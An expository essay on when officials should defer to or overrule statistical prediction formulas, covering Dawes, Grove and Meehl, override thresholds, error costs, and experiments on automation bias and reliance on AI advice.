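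Inconsistency alone can't explain why formulas fitted to outcomes predict better than experts. In Karelaia and Hogarth's expert tasks, the best weighted sum had an average accuracy of .74, far above both the experts and the models of those experts. Part of that gap exists only because fitted weights are more accurate on the cases used to fit them than on new cases. The rest comes from experts using the recorded facts differently from the best equation.

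### Why rough weights are good enough

The psychologist Robyn Dawes at first thought that models of judges worked because experts apply sound principles inconsistently, and the equation extracts those principles. He withdrew this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong." He had asked a research assistant to build equations with weights that were random except for their direction, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They built 10,000 equations for each set of data.

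The table comes from Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which summarises a 1974 article by Dawes and Corrigan. An "improper" model uses weights that have not been fitted to the outcome. The figures are correlations with the outcome, and those for judges, models of the judges and random weights are averages.

| What was predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
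|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Postgraduates' grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Professors' later ratings of postgraduates | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

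Random weights did at least as well as the judges in every row and about as well as the models of judges overall. Equal weights beat the models of judges every time and beat fitted weights in three of the four possible comparisons. The judges' weights seem to have added little beyond the correct sign for each predictor.

The fourth row exaggerates how badly the judges, a university admissions committee, did. Dawes had comparable committee ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. All of the students had also been admitted, so their ratings probably varied less than those of all applicants, which tends to lower a correlation.

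Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same facts usually rank people in similar ways. If one office counts fact X double and another counts an unrelated fact Y double, their scores still have a correlation of .80. If X and Y have a correlation of .5, as test scores and school grades might, the offices' scores have a correlation of about .93.

Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes says an office may need 15 or 20 past cases for each fact in the formula before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. A formula with 20 facts would need 300 or 400 past cases, while equal weights need none.

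An office has to put the facts on a common scale before adding them, since adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would make the grades irrelevant. That may be why Grove and Meehl found that simple sums of raw scores did worse than weighted equations. The choice of facts also matters. In Goldberg's data, equal weights on all 11 scores gave .34, but adding three of the scores and subtracting two others gave .44, close to the .46 of the best possible weights.

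Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. One of his examples is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity were unrelated to how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded from the biopsies did predict survival once Einhorn put them into an equation.

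A study of bankers shows how much a model's accuracy can depend on how the data are prepared. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models of them 72%. Dawes knew of no other published exception to Goldberg's finding. Some of the ratios had a few extreme values, and when Goldberg rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models beat their officers. Dawes also pointed out that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, gave the right answer for 80% of the firms.

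### Why experience doesn't close the gap

Seeing how cases turn out may not be enough for people to correct their weights. In an earlier study by Goldberg, which Grove and Meehl describe, judges learned the right answer immediately after each of 861 profiles and still did much worse than a short equation with equal weights. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people improved with practice, more in field studies than in the laboratory, but found no evidence that learning the outcomes caused the improvement. People improved more when researchers told them how the facts were related to the outcome.

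People learn little from single outcomes when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a police officer estimates that each woman in a group has a 20% risk of being attacked again, when the true risk is 30%. In 50 such cases the officer would expect 10 attacks and see 15 on average, but chance alone commonly moves such a count by three in either direction. The officer would need a careful record to notice the mistake, and few people keep such a record in memory.

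Memory makes this worse. Grove and Meehl quote the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss", and Dawes adds that people easily recall the striking case that defied a formula. Some predictions also help make themselves true. In one of Dawes's examples, a waiter who expects a poor tip gives worse service and so gets one.

Officials often can't see their own mistakes. A judge who detains a harmless defendant never finds out that the defendant was harmless, and neither do researchers, which is known as the selective labels problem. A formula built on the same court's records is missing the same outcomes, but its predictions are written down. Dawes suggests that clinicians also write down their predictions before they know what happens.

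### What a formula needs

Fitting a formula requires a recorded outcome. Dawes concedes that the studies mostly used short-term and rather shallow outcomes, such as grades and diagnoses, but he sees no reason why experts would do relatively better at predicting distant ones, which are harder for everybody to predict. His reply is fair about difficulty, but the recorded outcome may also be a poor proxy for what officials care about. A formula fitted to arrests predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A study that also scores predictions by arrests favours the formula over a parole officer who was trying to predict crime.

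An office that has no outcome data to fit a formula to can still agree on what matters, score each option and add up the scores. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it caused worse injuries. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do, and had ballistics experts rate the candidates on stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. Because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it. Equal weights settled the argument about priorities, but the totals could only be as good as the experts' ratings, since there was no later outcome to check them against.

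A formula also depends on people recording the facts honestly. The clerk who worked out Sarbin's grade predictions had nothing to gain from any particular answer. An officer filling in a police risk form may know that one more "yes" will commit a busy unit to weekly visits, or may think the woman is in more danger than the form will show, and may change an answer to lower or raise the risk level. The officer would in effect be overriding the formula, but the records would show that the officer accepted the computed level. A high acceptance rate like VioGén's could therefore hide a good deal of human judgment. The changed answers would also spoil the data for anyone who later wanted to improve the formula.

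### Formulas from somewhere else

Many offices use a formula built elsewhere, and their staff may object that it doesn't fit the local population. Grove and Meehl reply in part that a formula with a large advantage over staff judgment can lose half of it and still predict better. They add that staff come and go, and many trained elsewhere under supervisors with other theories, so the "subjective equation" in each person's head may fit the local population no better than the published one. If the best weights do differ between two places, equal weights will usually transfer better than weights fitted in either.

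The reply about the formula's lead is limited. As Grove and Meehl say, it applies to tasks where the formula's superiority is "rather strong", but in just over half of their 136 studies the formula had no clear lead over clinical prediction. They also assume that nobody has a positive reason to think the local population is very different.

The evidence that weights hardly matter is about their size, but a move to a new population can also change their correct direction. Suppose a formula adds up three unrelated facts, each of which has a correlation of .3 with the outcome. The total has a correlation of .52 with the outcome. If an office mistakenly counts one of the facts double, the correlation falls only to .49. If one fact stops predicting anything in the new population, it falls to .35, and if that fact starts to point the other way, to .17. This could happen with a fact such as earlier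 calls to the police. Several calls may be a sign of serious danger in a town where women trust the police, but where they don't, the women in most danger may never have called.

The clerk's count that Grove and Meehl recommend should reveal when a fact no longer helps predict the outcome, but it won't reveal that the recorded outcome is a bad proxy for the real one. If the new town's police rarely record domestic violence, a formula that rates nearly everyone as low risk will look accurate there, because the count uses the same incomplete records.

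The same problems can arise in one place over time. Grove and Meehl recommend rechecking any formula after several years, and doing new research after a major change, such as a new probation law, if there is good reason to think it affects accuracy. They know of no general finding about how long a formula stays accurate. Most staff would notice a new law without waiting for the data, but they would still have to guess how much difference it made.

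## When an official should overrule a formula

An official may know something decisive about one case that the formula does not take into account. In Meehl's example, as Grove and Meehl retell it, an equation puts a professor's chance of going to the cinema on a Friday night at 84%. A researcher then learns that the professor broke a thighbone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would ignore the equation. Psychologists now call this kind of exception a broken-leg case.

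Designers leave such facts out of the formula because each one is too rare to be worth including. Grove and Meehl accept that these facts still matter, because there may be a great many of them. If 50 unrelated facts each appeared in one file in 500, about one file in ten would contain at least one.

This example appeals to professionals who distrust formulas, because they too see things that a formula misses. Grove and Meehl think the example seldom helps these professionals, and they argue mostly from arithmetic.

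### The argument from disagreements

When an expert and a formula make yes-or-no predictions about the same people, they are both right or both wrong wherever they agree, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were right in most of those cases, they would be more accurate overall. The comparative studies show that they are not more accurate, and Grove and Meehl conclude that experts' broken-leg exceptions "tend to be incorrect".

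Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and an official overrides it in 100 of the 1,000. If 40 of the overrides correct errors and the other 60 replace correct predictions with wrong ones, 780 predictions are correct, and accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it proves less than Grove and Meehl concluded. It shows only that experts who are no more accurate than the formula overall are right in at most half of the cases where they disagree with it. Where the two were equally accurate, the experts were right in about half of those cases, so they did not tend to be wrong. The experts also made their judgments without seeing the formula's prediction, so they never decided to overrule it.

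The bigger gap, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge, is that most disagreements may have nothing to do with broken legs, the rare and decisive facts that an expert might spot. An expert often disagrees with a formula because she weights the same facts less well or applies her weights inconsistently. The overall results therefore can't show how often experts are right when they have spotted such a fact. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this.

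### Good overrides among bad ones

Grove and Meehl allow that bad disagreements with a formula may be "swamping" a smaller number of good ones. Suppose an official overrides a formula 100 times. Twenty of the overrides rest on clear exceptions and are right 90% of the time, so they correct 18 errors and reverse 2 correct predictions, a gain of 16. The other 80 rest on a general impression of the case and are right only 35% of the time, so they correct 28 errors and reverse 52 correct predictions, a loss of 24. Together, the overrides add 8 errors, even though the official is very good at recognising clear exceptions.

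| Policy | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Accuracy over 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| Free discretion | 46 | 54 | 79.2% |
| Clear exceptions only | 18 | 2 | 81.6% |

In this example, a high threshold for overrides works better than either a ban or free discretion. Grove and Meehl would recommend such a threshold if research confirmed that overriding the formula in clear exceptions improves accuracy. They also warn that only talking experts out of looking for broken legs could make matters worse, because the experts would still weight the evidence badly and judge inconsistently. If the official gave up the 20 good overrides and kept the other 80, accuracy would fall to 77.6%.

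The threshold can let through some doubtful overrides and still improve accuracy overall. Each one loses 0.3 of a correct prediction on average, so it would take about 50 of the 80 to cancel the gain of 16. But these figures are invented, and the gain depends heavily on the official being right in 90% of the "clear" exceptions. An official who was right in only 60% of them would gain 4 correct predictions, which about 13 doubtful overrides would cancel.

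In the hip-cast example, Grove and Meehl point to two near certainties that make an exception clear: the fact itself and its effect on the outcome. Anyone can check that the cast is there, and everybody knows that a person wearing one is unlikely to go out for the evening. A man who will be in prison for the next six months comes close to meeting both conditions if the question is whether he will turn up at his former partner's door. An officer's impression that a man has calmed down meets neither, because the officer may have misread him and nobody knows how well calm in a police interview predicts calm at home.

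### When one error is worse than the other

Counting correct predictions treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are in public decisions. In a footnote to *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, Meehl (1956) suggests deciding how many errors of one kind you would accept to avoid one of the other, and including that ratio in the calculation.

Suppose a missed danger is four times as bad as a needless intervention. If the chance of danger is *p*, doing nothing has an expected harm of 4*p*, and intervening has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Intervening is better when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 20%. An official should therefore override a low-risk score once the chance that it is wrong exceeds 20%, although most such overrides will prove unnecessary. If a missed danger were nine times as bad, the threshold would be 10%.

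Overriding a high-risk score is much harder to justify. If a missed danger is four times as bad as a needless intervention, the override is worthwhile only if the chance that the score is wrong exceeds 80%. The effect of the 100 overrides of which 40 were right therefore depends heavily on their direction. If all 100 raised a low score, the official prevented 40 missed dangers, equivalent to 160 needless interventions, but caused 60 needless interventions. The office is better off by the equivalent of 100 needless interventions, even though its accuracy fell. If all 100 lowered a high score, the official avoided 40 needless interventions but missed 60 dangers, and the office is worse off by the equivalent of 200.

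VioGén's old rule, which let officers raise a risk level but not lower it, makes sense on this reasoning. It would be a bad rule for a fraud score if wrongly stopping a family's benefit does more harm than paying a dishonest claim for another month.

Even a fairly weak warning sign can be worth acting on when missing a real case is much worse than raising a false alarm. Meehl imagines a test that detects 80% of patients with brain damage and wrongly flags 15% of the others, in a clinic where one patient in ten has brain damage. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 80 correctly and 135 wrongly, so a positive result is right only 37% of the time. Meehl's point was that a valid test can produce more mistakes than it prevents when the condition is rare, and the same must be true of many things that officials notice in low-risk files. If both errors were equally bad, an official should ignore a sign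 like this one. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, she should act on it, because the sign then only needs to be right more than 20% of the time.

An office that weighs the consequences this way should set the formula's cut-off to match. If the "low" category includes people with a 30% risk, the office should move the cut-off for everyone rather than leave each officer to correct it case by case. Once the cut-off is right, an officer needs a further fact about the case to justify raising the level.

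The ratio is also hard to settle. A unit that starts weekly visits to one woman may have to visit another less often, so the harm from a needless intervention depends on how busy the unit is. The woman suffers if the police miss a danger and the man suffers if they restrict him needlessly, and an office cannot determine from data alone how to weigh these harms.

### Bishop and Trout's case for deference

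The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout would set the threshold for overrides very high. Their paper *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (2002) observes that many experts accept that a formula will be right more often in the long run, yet reject it in the case in front of them. Bishop and Trout blame overconfidence. They cite work by Goldberg, by Sawyer, and by Leli and Filskov in which experts saw the formula's answer and could override it. The experts found more "broken legs" (exceptional facts that justify an override) than there were, and predicted less accurately than the formula alone. This is better evidence about overrides than a comparison with experts who judged without the formula. But it lumps all overrides together, so it counts more against letting experts override freely than against letting them do so only above a high threshold.

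*The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, a chapter in their 2005 book, discusses why false exceptions to these formulas are so tempting. One reason is that people see the patterns they expect. In a 1967 experiment, Chapman and Chapman randomly paired 45 drawings by psychiatric patients with six diagnoses and showed them to psychology students. Although there were no links between features of the drawings and the diagnoses, the students reported virtually the same links that clinicians said they had seen in practice.

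People are also far too sure of themselves. In another experiment, people who put the odds that they were right at 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time. This is a problem for any office that tells its staff to override a formula only when they are very sure, because people become very sure so easily. A rule about evidence would probably work better. For example, the office could require the official to name a fact that a colleague can check and explain why it changes the prediction.

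Bishop and Trout allow more freedom to experts who understand why a formula works. Doctors know why three of the four items in one formula for the extent of prostate cancer are informative (the fourth is age), and a doctor with a well-tested theory may be able to tell when those items will mislead. Most formulas about social behaviour have no such theory behind them, and for these Bishop and Trout advise resisting overrides "well beyond what intuitively seems reasonable". For example, researchers developed a 12-item guide for predicting violent reoffending on Canadian psychiatric patients, and it later worked in other groups. Bishop and Trout would use it to assess violent offenders in India even if they had no time to test it there. It might well do worse than in Canada, but they see no reason to think that unaided judgment would do better. They are happiest with an override suggested by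 a colleague who had built a formula for reoffending, which is to correct the formula if it gives a dead man any risk at all.

A review of *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* objects that the book mostly considers two policies, overriding the formula whenever you think you can do better and never overriding it. The review says the book neglects the option of setting a higher bar for overriding. This seems a little unfair, since the book quotes Meehl's advice to override when the situation is "as clear as a broken leg" and otherwise very seldom.

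The review is more convincing about the evidence. Bishop and Trout say that unstructured interviews make people's predictions worse, call this one of the most robust findings in psychology, and cite four studies. The reviewer found that the first study had mixed results and concerned military training schools, that two others covered only medical schools, and that the reference for the fourth was wrong. These citations are weak grounds for telling a caseworker to disregard what she learned in an interview.

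In his 2006 review in *Mind*, *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgement*, Stephen Stich asks how a good track record can tell anyone how they ought to reason. Bishop and Trout appeal to what they call an empirical claim, that good reasoning tends to have better outcomes. Stich can't see how anyone could test this without already having some other way to recognise good reasoning. This is a real problem for a theory of knowledge, but an office that wants to prevent attacks still has a reason to prefer whatever predicts them better, whether or not philosophers would call that good reasoning.

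### Unique people and reference classes

Many people feel that statistics about a group can't settle what to do about a person. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport argued that he either will or won't, and that someone who knew all the causes at work in his life could say which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this sort of argument by saying that if every patient were unique in that sense, clinical experience would be as useless as statistics, because a doctor could learn nothing from earlier patients.

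Grove and Meehl imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once and lets him choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. The odds clearly matter to the prisoner even though he will play only once. Meehl had already granted in 1956 that every patient is "absolutely, unqualifiedly unique". A standard description will therefore be wrong about each patient somewhere, but we usually don't know where, so we can expect changes based on guesswork to make it less accurate.

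These replies show that uniqueness is not a general excuse for ignoring a score. A harder problem remains, because everyone belongs to many groups, or "reference classes", with different frequencies. Grove and Meehl illustrate it with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. He was 75, and there were plenty of figures for white men of that age. His damaged heart valve raised the chance, his daily five-mile walk and having given up smoking lowered it, and his thickened heart muscle raised it again. Each figure is correct for its own group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group that has enough cases to give a stable frequency. But stability is a matter of degree, and the groups shrink quickly as facts are added. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 groups, so even 10,000 past cases would leave only about ten in each on average.

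The "30%" on an official's screen is an estimate for people who share certain recorded facts, and another sound formula that used other facts might give the same man 20%. An official who makes a broken-leg override is claiming to know that the person belongs to a narrower and more relevant group. We can tell from common sense that professors in hip casts rarely go to the movies, but nobody has counted the outcomes for men who seemed calmer at the second interview, so the official has little evidence to weigh against the figure for the larger group.

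Recht has a different complaint, that the contest between experts and formulas is "a rigged game". If we score predictions by their average success, and the future resembles the past, the best prediction for people with the same recorded facts depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them, which is what a statistical formula estimates. Suppose 100 women give identical answers on a form and 30 of them will be attacked again. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "no" for all of them, which is right 70 times. An official who predicted another attack for 30 of the women, picked at random, would be right only 58 times on average.

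The proof applies only to an official who knows nothing beyond the recorded facts. Its example also shows why relying on an average is uncomfortable, since all 30 errors fall on women who are in danger. An office can partly address this by giving missed dangers more weight in the average. If a missed danger counts four times as much as needless protection, the office should protect anyone whose risk is above 20%, which includes all 100 women in the example.

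### Experts as suppliers of information

An office can consistently use both clinical and statistical prediction if a fixed rule combines them. Professionals often say that they use both, and Grove and Meehl answer that nobody can follow two contradictory predictions at once. Their criticism is fair when an official looks at the score and the file and then decides by intuition, because she is still predicting clinically, with the score as one more item to think about.

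Drawing on a neglected part of Meehl's book, Dana and Thomas (2006) argue in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* that clinicians provide information that frequency tables can't capture, but that a mechanical rule should make the final decision. In their first study, prediction models that used only clinicians' speculations performed well compared with statistical regression models. In their second, people's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of smaller judgments.

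A police force could apply this by asking officers to rate how frightened a woman seems before the system computes the risk level, and giving the rating a weight in the formula if it proves predictive. An officer struck by a woman's fear could then influence the risk level without overriding the system.

This would deal with the kinds of private information that recur, and probably with many of the doubtful overrides too. It can't deal with a true broken leg, which is too rare for anyone to have put on the form or given a weight, so somebody still needs the power to override the formula in those cases. Bishop and Trout suggest building proven exceptions into a better formula afterwards, provided it stays simple enough to use.

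### What a prediction leaves out

Many public decisions depend on more than a prediction. A court sentencing a burglar has to consider what he deserves for this burglary, which doesn't depend on whether he is likely to commit another. A woman whose income is below the legal limit has a right to her benefit, even if a model correctly predicts that she will misreport her income next year. An official who overrules a risk score for reasons like these isn't claiming to predict better than the formula, so the 136 studies comparing clinical and statistical prediction have no bearing on whether the decision is right.

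Such reasons are easy to abuse, because "he deserves a second chance" often means "I think he will behave". Grove and Meehl point out that anyone who chooses an intervention is relying on some prediction of its effects. They say that practitioners who prefer a less accurate method because it feels more humane are using the client as a means to their own sentimental ends. Their argument is strong when the purpose is to treat or protect someone, but it doesn't apply to what people deserve or are entitled to. An office could ask officials to record whether they overrode a score because they thought it was wrong or because they thought it shouldn't decide the matter. It could check the first kind of override against outcomes, but the second would need a reviewer who can assess the official's argument.

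Some critics believe police violate a right to be "treated as an individual" when they infer a person's risk from crime statistics. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, interprets this as a right to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. On this reading, it matters who is harmed by a formula's errors. If its false alarms fall mostly on young men from one district, the innocent among them bear the burden of keeping everyone else safe, and greater overall accuracy would not necessarily correct that.

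*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that decision-makers should apply such a rule to someone only after taking due care to rule out that the person is an exception. How much care is due depends on the risk of harm, and a cursory look may be enough when little is at stake. This is mainly a duty to look for broken legs, the decisive facts that a formula leaves out, so it fits well with a high threshold for acting on them. Before recommending detention, an officer should read the whole file and follow up anything odd, then accept the score unless there is clear evidence of an exception. By this standard, an officer who recommends detention without opening the file has wronged the defendant even if the score was right.

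Officials may also owe people reasons for their decisions. A disclosed formula can provide these fairly well, because people can see which recorded facts counted and dispute any that are wrong. They can't do this with VioGén's secret formula or an officer's hunch. It is harder to answer someone who accepts every fact on the form but says she is still not like the others who gave the same answers. Only an official can hear her out, check whether what she says amounts to a broken leg, and explain the decision if it doesn't.

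## Laboratory experiments on following machines

An official has to look at the case to notice an unusual fact that makes a prediction wrong, such as a broken leg, and may see no reason to look once a computer has given an answer. Researchers can test this in a laboratory by showing people a wrong answer on a screen next to evidence that contradicts it and counting how many notice.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, is the best-known experiment of this kind. According to Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They gave most of their attention to keeping their aircraft's symbol lined up with a moving target, using a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and another whenever one of four gauges went into its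 red zone.

Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. It was right on 88 of 100 events. It displayed nothing on six events when the map or a gauge showed that a response was needed, and it displayed a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the map and gauges were always accurate.

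Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one of them followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages for the published paper. (In one passage Skitka puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six makes it 59%. She may have picked up the other error rate by mistake.)

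Even so, the aided students made 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for the unaided students. They made about 11 more correct responses on the events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer on the events where it was wrong.

### Why people stop checking

Skitka's simplest explanation is that people like to take shortcuts, and reading a prompt is easier than scanning four gauges. She also thinks that people see computers as authorities, and that they slack off when they share a job with a machine, much as they do when they share one with other people.

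The students' questionnaire answers fit the idea of shared responsibility fairly well. Those who felt the aid had taken responsibility off them made more omission errors (a correlation of .44) and commission errors (.66). Correlations can't show which came first, though, and a student who had stopped watching the gauges might well say afterwards that watching them was the aid's job.

Blind faith in the aid is a poorer explanation for why the students followed most of its wrong instructions. The aid announced 94% of events, but on average the students thought it announced only 81%, and they had a similarly low opinion of its instructions.

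Students with the aid flew no better than students without it, and they found the work just as hard. If the aid had let them neglect the gauges to concentrate on flying, they should have flown better. Divided attention must still matter to some extent, since the joystick task never stopped.

Experienced people can make the same mistake even when they know the rule that would prevent it. Aviation Today describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that this warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

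A second person doesn't necessarily help either. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a "co-pilot" shared responsibility for monitoring the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. The co-pilots were also doing multiplication problems, so they were not very attentive checkers, but busy managers who countersign forms are similarly distracted.

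Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey tried to bring such findings together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They call it complacency when someone supervising an automated process, usually while doing other things, checks it too rarely and so misses a fault. They use "automation bias" for errors people make with decision aids. They trace both to attention and conclude that both affect experts as well as beginners.

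A benefits officer who lets automatic payments run for months without checking any is complacent, while one who has read the file and still acts on a false fraud alert shows automation bias. Making officers open the file would help with complacency but perhaps not with the bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at everything they needed to reject it, which researchers call "looking but not seeing".

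### Right answers changed to wrong ones

Skitka's students never gave an answer before the prompt appeared. Medical researchers have often asked doctors for a diagnosis, shown them a computer's advice and then asked again, to see whether the advice changed their minds. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, screened 13,821 papers on decision aids, mainly in health care, and included 74. In a version of the review in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) found four studies that reported how often people gave up a correct answer after consulting the computer, which happened in 6% to 11% of cases.

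Of these studies, most of those for which Goddard reports both improved and worsened answers found a net benefit. In one from 1999, computer advice led to a newly correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and replaced a correct one with a wrong one in 6%. In another, from 2005, clinicians' accuracy rose from 29% to 50%, but they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases, which was about a quarter of the answers they had right to begin with. None of the four studies had a control group for these switches, and some people would change their minds on a second look without any advice.

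Goddard also pooled four controlled studies, three of which concerned the reading of heart traces. People who saw wrong computer output made the matching error 54% of the time, compared with 42% for people who did not see it. Wrong output raised the risk of a mistake by an estimated 26%, with an uncertainty range of 11% to 44%. Most of the errors in the aided group would probably have happened without the computer, so that group's error rate alone would overstate the computer's effect.

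### Does a heavy workload make it worse?

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even when people did one task at a time, although automation researchers had long believed it arose only when people did several at once. In single tasks, it typically appeared when people were diagnosing a problem and the machine's answer was hard to check. They suggest that the bias depends on mental load. But the evidence was thin, as only six of the studies came from health care and few reported a statistical comparison with people working without the machine.

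Lyell and colleagues then tested the idea on 120 medical students in their last two years of training. The students prescribed drugs for nine imaginary patients, and each patient's list contained one drug that would harm them. For some patients the prescribing software gave a correct alert, for others it missed the harmful drug and flagged a safe one, and for the rest it had no alerts. The researchers told the students that alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

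| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed the harmful drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Students withheld the safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The students' misses without alerts show that the task was hard, but wrong alerts clearly made performance worse. Students made about as many errors when the workload rose from six facts per case to 17, and interrupting them with a dose calculation had no significant effect. Goddard's review also found mixed evidence on workload, including a study in which harder trials made people inspect the data more closely.

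Caseloads may still matter in public offices, since an official with four minutes per file may not have the time to look things up that the students had. But the experiment suggests that giving people enough time won't by itself make them check.

### People who avoid the formula

Other experimenters have found people too reluctant to use a good formula. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, either their own or another participant's. The forecasts were about how well business students would do on their course, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants' pay depended on the accuracy of the forecaster they chose. Before choosing, some saw the model's forecasts and how they turned out, some the human's, some both and some neither.

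The humans' forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's for the students, and 90% to 97% more for the states. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had just seen it forecast more accurately than the human. They seem to have lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made bigger mistakes.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same figure, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants.

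They measured its influence by "weight on advice", which is how far people move towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 150 pounds, gets advice of 170 and settles on 160 has a weight on advice of .5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. The average was .45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and .30 when it was labeled as coming from other people.

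This shows a preference for algorithms over other people, but not that anyone relied on the algorithm too much. That depends on how good the advice is. If neither the person nor the adviser tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the weight that gives the most accurate final guess is

*h*² / (*h*² + *a*²)

where *h* is the typical size of the person's errors and *a* that of the adviser's. When the two are equally good the best weight is .5. When the adviser's errors are half as large, it is .8. An average of many people's guesses usually beats a single guess, so even people who gave the algorithm a weight of .45 probably relied on it too little.

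Differences in design explain why these findings don't contradict one another. Logg's participants saw no results before they took the advice, while Dietvorst's aversion appeared after people had watched the model make mistakes. Logg compared an algorithm with other people, whereas Dietvorst often made participants choose between a model and their own judgment, which most people think well of. Logg's participants also relied less on the algorithm when the alternative was their own estimate. Expertise mattered too, as national security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

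Seeing errors can't be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students believed that their aid was wrong nearly one time in five and still followed it. But they had about ten seconds to react to each event, while Dietvorst's participants had time to consider whether to use the model at all. The same person could quite possibly vote against using a risk score at a staff meeting and then accept its results repeatedly that afternoon. Officials usually have no say in whether their office buys the system, so Skitka's results may be the better guide to how they behave on ordinary days, though Dietvorst's may be more useful for the week after a notorious failure.

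### Wrong answers from AI

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a recent experiment in which radiologists very often followed wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. These drops overstate the loss of accuracy compared with working alone, because the correct suggestions presumably raised accuracy.

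Language models also explain their answers in fluent prose, and a plausible explanation could make a wrong answer harder to reject. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a reasonable concern that the studies it reviewed had not tested directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they diagnosed cases with a leading language model that was sometimes wrong.

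Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from using a tool such as a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps thinking about the problem. Their 359 participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. (In a well-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others.

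People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

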